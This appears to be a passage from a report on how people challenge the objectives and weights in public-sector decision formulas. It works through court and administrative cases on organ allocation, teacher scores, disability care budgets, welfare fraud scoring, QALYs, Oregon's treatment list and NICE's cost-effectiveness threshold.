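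In 2023 the OPTN told its kidney committee to focus first on the many donated kidneys that went unused and on those that went to patients out of turn, which delayed the new score. In 2025 the United States was still allocating kidneys by the older system of categories, so the 431 participants' weights did not yet determine who received a kidney.

### Children and adult hearts

On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced a change to its rules for allocating donor hearts. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children had ranked behind adults when the donor was 16 or over. From the following week, urgently ill children would rank ahead of adults for suitable hearts from adult donors. Few children die in circumstances that allow donation, and older children and teenagers can often use an adult's heart.

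According to official figures, children who urgently needed a heart transplant had been waiting about five times as long as adults who did. Children who wait longer spend more time on machines that support the heart and are more likely to become too ill for a transplant. Children's heart specialists and families had campaigned for a change, and members of parliament raised the matter in debates on a health bill in late November. The timing suggests that this pressure contributed to the change, though NHS Blood and Transplant may already have been planning it.

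Families could not have won this change by appealing a child's test results, because the old rule placed the child behind adults even when every result was correct. The figures on waiting times made the disparity hard to defend, but they did not show that children should come first. A new rule could have aimed for equal waits, or ranked adults and children together by urgency. NHS Blood and Transplant chose to give children priority, and expects this to increase their heart transplants by a third. The change does not increase the number of donor hearts, so some adults who would have received one under the old rule will now wait longer.

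## What can a court do about an objective?

The families who wanted children to get donor hearts first had to persuade the body that writes the rules. People who cannot persuade such a body sometimes sue it. A judicial review tests only whether a public body acted lawfully, so C cannot simply ask a judge for better weights. C has to argue that the council had no power to adopt its present weights, or that it adopted them unlawfully.

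### Six grounds for a challenge

Lawyers in different countries classify the grounds differently, but most challenges to an objective use one of six arguments. Here is how each would apply to the invented council.

| Ground | What C would have to show | What the council could still do after losing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Parliament created the programme for people in the greatest difficulty, and the formula serves another aim | Adopt any other formula that serves that purpose |
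| Required considerations | The council had a legal duty to consider applicants' housing and never did | Consider housing and give it very little weight |
| Consultation | The council had to consult residents before adopting the formula and did not | Consult them and adopt the same formula |
| Discrimination | The formula puts disabled applicants at a disadvantage that the council cannot justify | Keep its aim and pursue it in a less harmful way |
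| Proportionality | The council interferes with a right, such as privacy, more than its aim warrants | Keep its aim and collect less data |
| Irrationality | No sensible council could have adopted the formula | Choose anything within a wide range, including a rather poor formula |

The leading English case on whether a legal power was used for its intended purpose concerned the weights in a formula. In the 1960s, dairy farmers in south-east England complained that the national milk board's regional prices gave them too little credit for being close to London. The law allowed the minister of agriculture to send such complaints to a committee of investigation, but he refused. In Padfield v Minister of Agriculture (1968), the House of Lords held that he had to use his discretion to further the law's purposes, and that his reasons for refusing did not further them. The minister then referred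 the complaint. The committee agreed with the farmers, but the minister left the prices as they were.

C's best hope is a statute that specifies whom the programme is for. If Parliament set it up for residents "in greatest need", the council would struggle to defend a formula that gives the place to someone who already rates life at 7. If the statute simply empowers the council to improve residents' wellbeing, giving the place to either B or C serves that purpose. A challenge on grounds of irrationality would almost certainly fail. Under the Wednesbury test, named after a 1947 case, English judges ask whether a decision is so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it, and plenty of reasonable people count everyone's points equally.

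Discrimination law requires more from the defendant. If a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, the body that uses it usually has to show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, so the council would have to name its aim and defend it. But low life satisfaction is not a protected characteristic, so C would have to show that the formula disadvantages a protected group, such as disabled people. Discrimination law also covers private companies, which judicial review generally does not. A borrower who objects to a bank's objective would normally have to rely on discrimination, data protection or consumer law.

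### Individual hearings and general rules in the United States

Under the US Constitution, the right to a hearing depends on whether officials are judging a case or making a rule. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in two disputes about taxes in Denver.

In Londoner v. Denver (1908), the city had paved a street and divided the cost among the owners of the adjoining land. The owners could object in writing, but the city council fixed the charges without hearing them. The court held that they were entitled to argue their objections in person and, if necessary, to offer proof. In Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization (1915), state officials had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%, and a landowner complained that it had not had a hearing. The court found no right to one. Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule covers more than a few people, they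 cannot all have a direct voice in making it. Their "power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule" protects them instead.

Suppose officials had valued a warehouse at $10,000 and the 40% increase raised that to $14,000. Under Londoner, an owner whose warehouse had burned down before the valuation would have a strong claim to a hearing. An owner who thought 40% was too much for the whole city would have to lobby the officials or vote against the politicians who appointed them. A is like the first owner, and C is like the second.

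Holmes had a practical point, since hearing every property owner in Denver would have taken far too long. His alternative works less well for C. Denver's property owners were numerous and influential, and they all wanted lower valuations. People with very low life satisfaction are a small group, and perhaps no candidate has ever campaigned on the weights an analyst chose. Legislatures later addressed part of this problem. The federal Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to publish most proposed rules and consider public comments, and the states have similar laws.

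### The duty to inquire in the United Kingdom

British courts also expect officials to find out what they need to know. The duty comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. As Huq recounts, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information to answer it. The minister had never established whether the council could manage without the teachers, so his order was unlawful.

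A public body's duty to inquire before it makes a decision is limited. In a 2014 case about the remains of Richard III, the High Court held that the body itself decides how far to inquire. A judge may intervene only if no reasonable authority could have believed that it knew enough. In 2019 the Court of Appeal added that the wider an official's discretion is, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

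In December 2026, Huq argued that when an AI system materially influences a decision, officials should have to inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the Wednesbury test is strict enough for this, and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing test is strict enough, because the more an authority relies on a recommendation, the more irrational it is to know nothing about the system that produced it.

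In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled under equality law that South Wales Police had never taken reasonable steps to check whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept the training data confidential, but the judges did not accept that as an excuse. They did not question the police's aim of finding wanted people in a crowd.

Huq's proposal would be useful against a bad proxy. A public hospital that used predicted cost to find the sickest patients could hardly call the system suitable if it had never compared cost with illness. The proposal would help C much less, because the council knows exactly what its formula does and has decided that a point is worth the same to everyone. With more inquiry, the council would learn how often people like C lose, but it could still lawfully keep the weights.

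### Houston's teachers

The Houston case tested both the calculation of a score and the choice of what to measure. The school district's EVAAS model compared the growth in test results of a teacher's students with the state average for the same grade or course. The district then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and used the result to sort teachers into five categories. Teachers with a result below −2 were in the lowest category. Suppose two teachers' students both fall 3 points short of the average growth, with a standard error of 1.6 for the first teacher and 1.4 for the second. Their results are about −1.9 and −2.1, so only the second teacher is in the lowest category.

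The district used these scores aggressively. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It removed between 20% and 25% of those teachers each year in the three school years from 2011 to 2014. The union's president identified 12 members whose contracts the district had moved to end because of low scores. The union and nine teachers sued, and the district asked the judge, Stephen Smith, to reject all four of their claims without a trial.

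Smith allowed one claim to continue, that the teachers had no fair chance to defend themselves. Neither they nor the district could see how the company behind EVAAS calculated the scores, and the district never checked them. Even the teachers' expert, who had far more access to the code than any teacher, could not reproduce a score. Smith relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs after drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because a drug test detects a substance, while experts still disagreed about whether EVAAS measured good teaching.

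In a footnote, he separated the two kinds of challenge in almost the same way as this report. For the fair-hearing claim, he treated a score as accurate if the company had calculated it correctly by its own method from the right data. Under the claim that the system was irrational, he considered whether a correctly calculated score measured a teacher's effectiveness.

That claim failed. The teachers argued that EVAAS was volatile, disagreed with other measures of good teaching, and was biased against teachers with certain types and sizes of class. Smith held that even if all of this was true, the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". One of the teachers' experts had conceded that the scores correlated with effectiveness, if effectiveness meant raising test results. Smith quoted a Tennessee judge's examples of measures that would be irrational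 enough to fail, such as rating teachers in Tennessee by the test scores of students in Arizona or by whether Nashville's baseball team had a winning season. The teachers also lost their claims that the system was too vague and that it denied them equal treatment.

The case did not go to trial. The district said it had stopped using EVAAS in 2016, though it was still considering models of this kind, including EVAAS. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that in October 2017 the district agreed to stop using the system and pay $237,000 of the union's legal fees. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said this effectively ended dismissals based on such scores, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

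The teachers got rid of the target variable without persuading the judge that it was the wrong one. They could do this because each score depended on all the others, so checking one required everyone's data, and no individual hearing could be fair while the company kept its method secret. The same argument would not work against a transparent formula, so if the company had published its code and data, the district could probably have kept dismissing teachers for low scores. Houston Landing's *HISD teachers union sues district over new educator evaluation system* reports that the union later sued again over a different evaluation system, complaining that the district had not consulted teachers and community members as state law requires.

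### Home care in Arkansas

Disabled people in Arkansas won a challenge to an algorithm because the state had not consulted the public properly, but the state restored the algorithm within days. Nurses had previously judged how many hours of home care a disabled person should receive under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state's Department of Human Services replaced their judgment with an algorithm that sorted people into groups with similar needs. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), claimants with profound physical disabilities said the change had cut their hours by 43% on average. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new rule because the claimants were likely to win.

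They won in May 2018. Judge Wendell Griffen found that the department had not given the public adequate notice before adopting the rule, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). He banned the algorithm until the department adopted it properly. He ruled on a Monday. The department proposed an emergency rule, a committee of legislators approved it the same week, and the State of Arkansas' *Arkansas Administrative Rules* lists it as filed that Friday.

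Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state's supreme court overturned his order. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, he thought the department had offered no evidence to justify an emergency and appeared to have got around the original ruling by going to the legislature. Nothing in the record showed that the department had asked federal officials whether it could allocate hours another way.

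The 2018 judgment therefore left the objective unchanged and changed the formula for a few days at most. Griffen's reasoning did not require the department to give anyone more care. The department did replace the algorithm in 2019 with a new assessment and a list of standard times for care tasks. Coding errors revealed during the litigation and years of bad publicity may have contributed as much as the ruling on notice.

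Consultation might have mattered more before the original change, when officials had not yet reorganised the programme around the new system. A nurse or a patient could have told the department what a 43% cut would do to someone who needs help getting out of bed. By 2018, the department could present a return to the old arrangements as an emergency.

### Care budgets in Idaho

In the federal case K.W. v. Armstrong, the court examined the model more closely. Idaho used a formula to set the yearly budgets that paid for adults with developmental disabilities to get help at home and in the community. Many budgets fell in 2011. When families asked why, the state refused to disclose the formula and called it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued in 2012, and the case eventually covered about 4,000 people.

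Judge B. Lynn Winmill first made the state disclose the formula, so the claimants' experts could examine how it was built. Its designers had thrown out most of the records they collected because so many were incomplete or contained errors. In 2016 Winmill held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment before the state takes something from a person. He also found that the state's notices did not properly explain the cuts and that its appeals process could not make up for the formula's faults.

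The Houston judge had required only that teachers be able to check the calculation. Winmill required a formula that predicted people's needs reasonably well, and regular testing to show that it still did. In the notation of the earlier account of objectives, he was concerned with the size of each person's *g*. He did not say how much care a disabled adult ought to have, or that Idaho should spend more. If a legislature had openly cut every budget by a tenth, that would have raised different legal questions, which would not have included the formula's accuracy.

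The state agreed in a January 2017 settlement to develop a new method, but more than five years later it was still working on one. In the meantime, an injunction (a court order) limited cuts to people's budgets. That protection mattered a great deal to the claimants, perhaps more than a new formula would have, but the judge could not make the state design a good replacement quickly.

### Welfare fraud in the Netherlands

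Dutch campaigners challenged the law that authorised a system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*). SyRI let public agencies combine their records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and housing to identify people who might be committing fraud. The government had used it in poor neighbourhoods and would not reveal how it identified a risk, because it said fraudsters could then avoid detection.

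The Hague District Court ruled in February 2020 that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). A government may interfere with that right for a legitimate aim if the interference is necessary and proportionate, so the judges had to assess the aim and the means separately. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* reports, in a somewhat disappointed tone, that the judges accepted detecting fraud as a "pressing social need". But they rejected the means because the legislation did not fairly balance fighting fraud against intruding on people's privacy. It was not transparent enough for anyone to check how the system worked, or whether it singled out people because they were poor or had a migrant background.

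The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. This was the broadest result of the four, since the court disapplied an act of parliament and its judgment protected people who had never been flagged. But the state continued to pursue the same aim, and in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed another law that lets agencies share data to fight fraud and organised crime. Critics nicknamed the law "Super SyRI".

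A proportionality test could in principle let a court review an algorithm's objective, because the judge has to assess how important the aim is before deciding what it can justify. In practice, governments describe their aims broadly, for example as detecting fraud, which almost nobody opposes. A narrower description, such as "finding fraud among benefit claimants in poor districts before looking for it anywhere else", would be much harder to defend.

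### The French family-benefits score

A similar dispute reached France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, in October 2024. CNAF, the national family-benefits fund, gives each household a score and uses it to help decide whom to check. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, reports more than 13 million scores a month, based on data about more than 32 million people. The group brought the case with 14 other organisations, and ten more joined in January 2026. The organisations say that a low income, unemployment, and receiving the minimum income or disability benefits all raise a household's score.

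The target variable is part of the problem. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2024), the score predicts the probability of an overpayment, whatever its cause. A cleaner whose hours change every month has many more chances to misreport her income than someone on a steady salary, even if both are honest. The fund could reply that it has to recover overpayments whether or not anyone intended them. But it could have chosen to predict deliberate fraud, or to look equally hard for families it had underpaid.

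The claimants want the court to ban the algorithm. They argue that it breaches data protection law and discriminates indirectly. If the judges reject that, the claimants argue that it discriminates directly or, failing that, has no legal basis. CNAF and the responsible minister asked the court in early 2025 to dismiss the case. In October 2025 the Defender of Rights, the French ombudsperson, told the court that CNAF had not shown that checking some protected groups more often was a necessary and appropriate way to pursue its legitimate aims. A brief from ANAS, a social workers' association and one of the claimants, quotes her opinion. She objected to the means but, like the Dutch judges, treated the aims as legitimate.

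CNAF changed its system while the case was pending. In 2025 its ethics committee, which includes associations of benefit recipients, discussed a new model with 17 variables. CNAF (2025) grouped the variables under the household, its resources, its benefits and recent changes in its file, and compared the model's performance with the existing model's. The new model has been in use since January 2026. On 15 January CNAF published its source code, having previously refused to release the code of a model in use. The claimants welcomed the release but continued the case. In February, La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that an internal CNAF study covers both the new model and the old one. The claimants say this study acknowledges discriminatory effects. La Quadrature du Net was also still waiting for the code of the old model, which was in use when the dispute began.

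As of the February filing, there was no judgment. The claimants had expected a public hearing in spring 2026. They want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which would add to the delay but could produce a ruling for the whole EU. A new model and more disclosure came during the litigation, but the score still selected families for checks. Some experts interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal*, who used this system as their test case, thought explanations and appeals achieve little when the policy behind a system conflicts with the values those safeguards are meant to protect.

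### Fuller's spider web

Judges have reasons besides timidity to be reluctant to choose objectives. In an essay published posthumously in 1978, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that courts are badly suited to what he called polycentric problems, which he compared to a spider web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others.

One of his examples is a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums in equal shares. A judge could not assign the paintings one at a time, because the value of each to a museum depends on which others it gets. If one museum receives the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the George Bellows more, so the judge would have to reconsider the earlier decisions after each new one.

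Fuller's argument depends on his view that people affected by a judgment take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments, which the judge uses to decide. When a decision affects thousands of people in different ways, most of them cannot take part, and the two sides may not know who those people are. Fuller expected a judge in that position to impose a solution that fails, consult people informally outside the hearing, or redefine the problem as a simpler one.

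Weights are a good example of his problem. Suppose a patient with unbearable itching persuaded a judge to add 500 points to the score of everyone with that condition. The supply of livers would stay the same, so each extra transplant for this group would leave someone else without that organ. Some of those people would be closer to death than the recipients, and none would have been represented in court. The next claimant might ask for 500 points too, and if everyone got them, the ranking would be the same as it was before the first case.

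Fuller acknowledged that this is a matter of degree, since almost every dispute affects people outside it to some extent. The legal scholar Jeff King goes further, noting that tax cases can affect the whole public budget and that nobody proposes to keep judges out of tax law. King's point refutes any general rule against hearing such cases, but it doesn't give a judge a method for setting weights, because a tax judge has a statute to interpret and C's judge may have nothing comparable.

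### Waldron on judges and voters

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, objects to judges settling contested values even where they could do it competently. In a 2006 article he asks the reader to imagine a society with decent elections and courts, in which most people take rights seriously but disagree in good faith about what those rights require. His argument runs roughly as follows:

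1. The society needs a procedure for settling these disagreements.
2. Judges are not reliably better than legislators at finding the right answer, and they are often distracted from the moral issue by texts and precedents.
3. Legislatures treat citizens more nearly as equals, because each citizen has a vote in choosing the people who decide.
4. So courts should not be able to overrule legislatures on such questions.

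He adds that judges also settle their disagreements by counting votes, so a court that splits five to four has used majority rule among nine people instead of millions.

The argument is strong where elected representatives have considered the question. If the councillors debated C's weights and voted against them, a judge who preferred C's view of fairness would need more than that preference to justify overruling them. Critics reply that the second premise is doubtful for unpopular minorities, whom legislators have little incentive to protect. Waldron partly anticipates this objection by limiting his argument to societies where most people care about minority rights.

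He is also writing only about courts that refuse to apply legislation, and says that judicial review of officials' decisions raises different issues. Officials or their contractors make most of the choices inside an algorithm. Smith, for example, did not overrule voters when he held that Houston's teachers must be able to check their scores.

The SyRI judgment, on the other hand, is the kind Waldron opposes, because unelected judges set aside a law that parliament had passed. Yet OpenGlobalRights reports that the law went through parliament in 2014 without meaningful debate, and that several legislators later had trouble remembering their part in it. Waldron's respect for legislatures depends on representatives arguing before they vote. Judges who send a matter back to a legislature that did not meaningfully debate it may be serving democracy by giving representatives another chance to do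 so.

### What judges can order without choosing the objective

Fuller and Waldron give good reasons to keep judges from setting the weights themselves, but not much reason to stop them from ordering a public body to disclose its formula, give reasons, consult the people affected, or decide again. These orders leave the choice with people who can adjust all the interdependent parts of a policy together and who answer to voters, directly or indirectly.

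Disclosure has probably done the most. The Idaho claimants could attack the formula's data only after the judge made the state reveal it, and English judges made the health body NICE release a working copy of an economic model to the drug company Eisai. If the council had to publish how often applicants who start below 3 lose to applicants who start above 6, C could argue from more than a single file, and people outside the case, such as journalists and councillors, could use the figures too.

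An order to give reasons would require the council to explain why it counts each point equally. If the judge required an answer to C's objection, the council could not simply reply that the formula gave B 6 and C 3.75. The council might have an excellent answer. But if an analyst had left the weights at 1 because that was the spreadsheet's default, the councillors would have to decide for the first time how to weight the points.

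Of these orders, consultation and a fresh decision are the weakest when officials have already made up their minds. The milk farmers got the same prices after the fresh decision, and Arkansas restored its algorithm in less than a week. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes, advises challengers to frame their complaints in terms of procedural rights as well as technical arguments, and to treat implementation as a separate stage that needs continued pressure after a victory. Both pieces of advice fit these cases, because every claimant who won did so at least partly because of how officials had acted, and several then had to fight over what would replace the old system.

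A judge can make a fresh decision less of a formality by specifying what it must include. The order could require the council to publish at least two alternative sets of weights with their predicted effects, hear from low-scoring applicants, and hold a recorded vote by a certain date. These requirements would not oblige the councillors to agree with C, but if they rejected C's weights, they would have to do so in public, with the likely results in front of them. Courts sometimes give detailed instructions about digital services. The Conseil d'État's *Public services* describes its May 2026 order that the French state take several measures so that foreigners could actually use the online platform for their applications.

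## Can the measure of wellbeing itself be challenged?

If a judge ordered the council to justify its formula, the council could point out that the UK Treasury recommends the WELLBY to officials. A standard measure is easy to defend, so C would then have to take the dispute to whoever sets the standard. People have disputed official measures of benefit for more than thirty years, mostly in health care, where the usual measure is the QALY.

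No public body seems to run an automated system that maximizes a wellbeing index for a whole population, so these disputes apply to such a system only by analogy. The closest cases are the life-years formulas for donated organs and Oregon's computer-ranked list of medical treatments from 1990. In most of the other disputes, officials considered the figures before making a decision, so a flaw in the measure did not automatically become a flaw in the decision.

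### How to calculate a QALY

Quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, are years of life multiplied by a score for health quality. Full health scores 1, and a state as bad as being dead scores 0. Researchers often get the scores by describing an illness to members of the public and asking how much life they would give up to avoid it. Someone who thinks ten years with the illness are as good as six years in full health gives it a score of 0.6.

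Suppose a drug costs £250,000 and gives ten more years to people who would otherwise die now. Some are otherwise in full health. Others also have a permanent disability with a score of 0.6, which the drug does not affect.

| Patients | Score | Extra years | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the disability | 1.0 | 10 | 10 | £25,000 |
| With the disability | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | £41,667 |

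A health service that pays up to £35,000 per QALY would buy the drug for the first group and refuse it to the second. Health services seldom compare patients this way, because they usually make one decision for everyone with a given illness. But the same arithmetic lowers the value of any life-saving treatment for a condition that leaves survivors disabled, such as muscular dystrophy.

Disabled people object to both the score and its use. They argue that members of the public who have never had a disability imagine it to be worse than it is. If people who live with this disability rated it at 0.9, the second group would gain nine QALYs at £27,778 each, and the health service would buy the drug. Better surveys could resolve this objection to the score, but not the objection to its use, which is that ten years of a disabled person's life should count as ten years whatever the score.

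A higher score has a drawback for disabled people too. At a score of 0.6, a treatment that cured the disability for ten years would gain four QALYs. At 0.9 it would gain one, and at 1.0 it would gain none, so the health service would have no reason to pay for it. Some analysts therefore count every added year as a year in full health, and use quality scores only for the years a patient would have lived anyway. This gives both groups ten units for the life-saving drug and still gives four for the cure. The drawback is that a drug that adds ten years in constant pain scores the same as one that adds ten comfortable years, though most patients would prefer the comfortable years.

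### Oregon's list of treatments

In 1989 Oregon decided to offer Medicaid to more of its poor residents and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. It gave the job of ranking the treatments to a commission which, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported, had five doctors, four members of the public, a public health nurse and a social worker. The commission's first list, in 1990, had a computer rank treatments by this ratio:

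cost ÷ (improvement in quality of life × years the improvement lasts)

The physician David Hadorn published some of the results in 1991. A splint for a painful jaw joint cost $98.51 and improved the patient's quality of life by 0.16 for five years. Removing an inflamed appendix cost $5,744 and improved it by 0.97 for 48 years. Both treatments cost about $123 per QALY, and the splint ranked 376th, just above the life-saving appendectomy at 377th.

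Oregonians thought this was absurd, and the commission dropped the list. Many of its estimates of cost and duration were crude, so better data would have changed where some treatments ranked. But if the figures for these two were right, their ranking followed from the formula. The state could buy 58 splints for the price of one appendectomy, and the formula treated making 58 people's jaws slightly more comfortable as equal to saving one person's life. Hadorn argued that people objected because they feel a duty to rescue someone who is about to die, which a ratio of cost to benefit doesn't include.

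The commissioners started again. They sorted treatments into broad categories, ranked the categories by what they took to be the community's values, and moved individual treatments by hand. The new list had 709 entries, with bacterial pneumonia at the top and treatment for babies born without brains at the bottom. The legislature agreed to pay for the first 587.

Oregon's plan departed from federal Medicaid rules, so the state needed permission from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). In August 1992, a month after the main provisions of the Americans with Disabilities Act came into force, HHS (1992) refused. It found considerable evidence that the list assumed a disabled person's life was worth less than other lives. Oregon had used a telephone survey to score states of health, and its own commission had noticed that people who had experienced a problem thought it was less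 severe than people who had not experienced it did.

Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had made only a limited difference. HHS answered with the state's own statistical test, which replaced every survey score with 0.5. More than 120 treatments moved at least 30 places, and one moved 161. This was a strong reply because it showed how much the disputed numbers affected the result, and few people who challenge a formula have such a test. HHS also objected that the state would pay for a liver transplant for cirrhosis unless alcohol had caused it, although Oregon had given no medical reason for the difference.

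HHS told the commissioners not to use "quality of life" or "ability to function" in their adjustments at all, rather than only asking for a better survey. It objected that both favoured people whom treatment would restore to full independence. Oregon could still consider a treatment's cost and effectiveness, but it is hard to say how effective a hip replacement is without mentioning the patient's ability to walk. Some Oregonians suspected that President George H. W. Bush, who was running for re-election, did not want voters to associate him with rationing.

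The commission discarded the survey and ranked treatments mainly by how they changed the chance of death or disability. The Clinton administration conditionally approved a revised plan in March 1993, and the plan took effect the following year. The disabled people who objected had therefore changed the measure through a government department that could withhold its consent. *The "Oregon Plan" and the ADA*, a law article on the dispute, proposes a balancing test for courts facing similar conflicts.

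Oregon later returned to explicit weights. The Oregon Health Evidence Review Commission's *Prioritization Methodology* gives 75 points to managing chronic disease, 70 to contraception and similar services, 65 to comfort for the dying, and 40 to treating fatal conditions such as appendicitis. These weights are only part of each treatment's score, so appendicitis need not rank below contraception. According to the commission's *Prioritized List Overview*, the commission meets in public and reviews the whole list every two years. An Oregonian who thinks 40 is too low can at least say so at a meeting. In 2022, however, the state agreed to stop using the list to decide Medicaid coverage by 2027.

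### American limits on QALYs

In the Affordable Care Act of 2010, Congress barred the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which funds comparisons of medical treatments, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to recommend care. It also barred the health secretary from using such a threshold to decide what Medicare, the public insurance for older people, will cover. The ban extends to similar measures that discount the value of a life because of a disability.

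HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024) applies to a much larger group, namely organisations that receive federal health funding, such as hospitals and state Medicaid programmes. Its section on value assessment, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Value assessment methods* (2024), bars them from using a measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny someone an equal opportunity to get care. Groom Law Group's *HHS Updates Regulations Implementing Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act* notes that they may still use value assessments in ways that do not discriminate.

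Under this rule, a state could not deny disabled patients the American equivalent of the £250,000 drug on the grounds that they would gain six QALYs instead of ten. It could probably still use QALYs to compare two treatments for back pain. Patient groups had asked for a broader rule in comments on the draft. AAFA (2023), an asthma and allergy charity, and its co-signatories pointed out that the 2010 statute is not limited to measures of life extension.

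The provision is still in the regulations. HHS's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* amended the rules in May 2026, but only to give organisations more time to make their websites and apps accessible.

Unusually, these laws let a patient who complains to HHS about one refusal object to the measure behind it, because Congress and HHS have already made one kind of discounting unlawful. The complaint can get rid of a bad measure, but the patient has no say in what replaces it.

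### NICE and the working model

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses QALYs to recommend which treatments the National Health Service should fund. In 2006 it restricted three Alzheimer's drugs to patients at a moderate stage of the disease, because the drugs seemed too expensive for the benefit they gave to people with mild symptoms. Eisai, which made one of the drugs, took NICE to court.

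The High Court rejected five of Eisai's six claims in 2007, as BioCentury's *U.K. court favors Eisai in AD ruling* (2008) recounts. The company won only on discrimination, because NICE had relied on a test of memory and language that could misjudge people with learning disabilities or limited English. Eisai then appealed over the economic model. NICE had given it a read-only copy of the spreadsheet, so the company could not change a number to see how the results changed.

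A simplified example shows why that mattered. Suppose a drug costs £5,000 more than current care, saves £2,000 in nursing-home fees and gains 0.1 QALYs. The cost per QALY is £3,000 ÷ 0.1, or £30,000. If the true saving is £2,500, the cost per QALY falls to £25,000, and if it is £1,500, it rises to £35,000. Anyone can work this out with three numbers, but in a model with thousands of linked cells, a critic has to run the calculation to find out which assumptions matter.

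The Court of Appeal ruled in 2008 that fairness required NICE to release a working copy of the model. According to Legal Action Group's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE*, people whom a public body consults must have a chance to undermine the model it relies on, and administrative difficulty is not usually a good enough reason to refuse. NICE had worried about delay, but the judges thought the extra time and cost should not weigh heavily in an appraisal that was already long, according to PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling*. They also found no duty of confidentiality over a model the health department had paid for. Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case* reports that NICE could not take the case further and agreed to release working models to consultees on request.

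After Eisai examined the model, NICE still restricted the drugs for people with mild symptoms. It lifted the restriction only in 2011, after considering new evidence and a new model. The lasting effect was that companies and patient groups could test NICE's assumptions in every later appraisal before it made a decision. This helps those who can afford an economist more than it helps a small charity.

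### Appealing a recommendation and changing the threshold

Companies, patient groups and professional bodies that take part in an appraisal can also appeal to a NICE panel. They can argue that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers, or made a recommendation that is unreasonable given the evidence. If the panel agrees, it normally sends the recommendation back to the committee. For example, a muscular dystrophy charity could complain that the committee ignored a survey of patients' quality of life. It would struggle to appeal by arguing that QALYs undervalue disabled people, or that the NHS should pay more for each QALY, because the committee had to use both the measure and the threshold.

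The threshold can change quickly when ministers want it to. NICE had long treated a medicine as good value if it cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise that range as part of a deal with the United States on medicine prices and tariffs. NICE said it would apply a range of £25,000 to £35,000 as soon as it had the legal power.

*Changes to NICE regulations* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) describes a five-week consultation, which opened on 9 December, on letting the health secretary set the threshold. The regulations came into force on 24 March 2026 and also ended NICE's duty to consult on procedural changes that result from a minister's direction (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026). NICE has since applied the higher range, including to appraisals already under way. *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*,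 by the health economics research organisation OHE, describes this as the first increase in 20 years and cites NICE's estimate that it will lead to three to five more recommended medicines a year.

Patients who get one of those medicines will benefit, but others may lose. Economists at the University of York estimated in 2015 that ordinary NHS care produces a QALY for about £13,000. At that rate, £1 million buys about 77 QALYs of ordinary care, compared with about 29 if it is spent on a medicine at the top of the new range. If the money comes out of the existing budget, the people who lose those 77 QALYs will be on waiting lists for many services, and most will never know that a threshold affected them. The York estimate is disputed, and ministers could avoid the loss by adding money to the budget.

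The Department of Health and Social Care's stated aim was democratic control. Its *Impact assessment NICE regulations cost-effectiveness threshold* explains that ministers may lower the threshold as well as raise it, to suit the government's other objectives. Most respondents to the consultation opposed the loss of NICE's duty to consult. The department replied that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a decision that belongs to the elected government (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Government to implement changes to NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, 2026).

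The argument that ministers should choose the threshold is strong, because economists cannot settle how much the public should pay for a year of healthy life. But it supports moving the consultation from NICE to the minister, not abolishing it. Under the new rules, a health secretary could lower the threshold by £5,000, and NICE would have no duty to consult patients.

### The price of a WELLBY

The Treasury's guidance on appraising public projects, the Green Book, has had a supplement on wellbeing since 2021. The supplement values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000.

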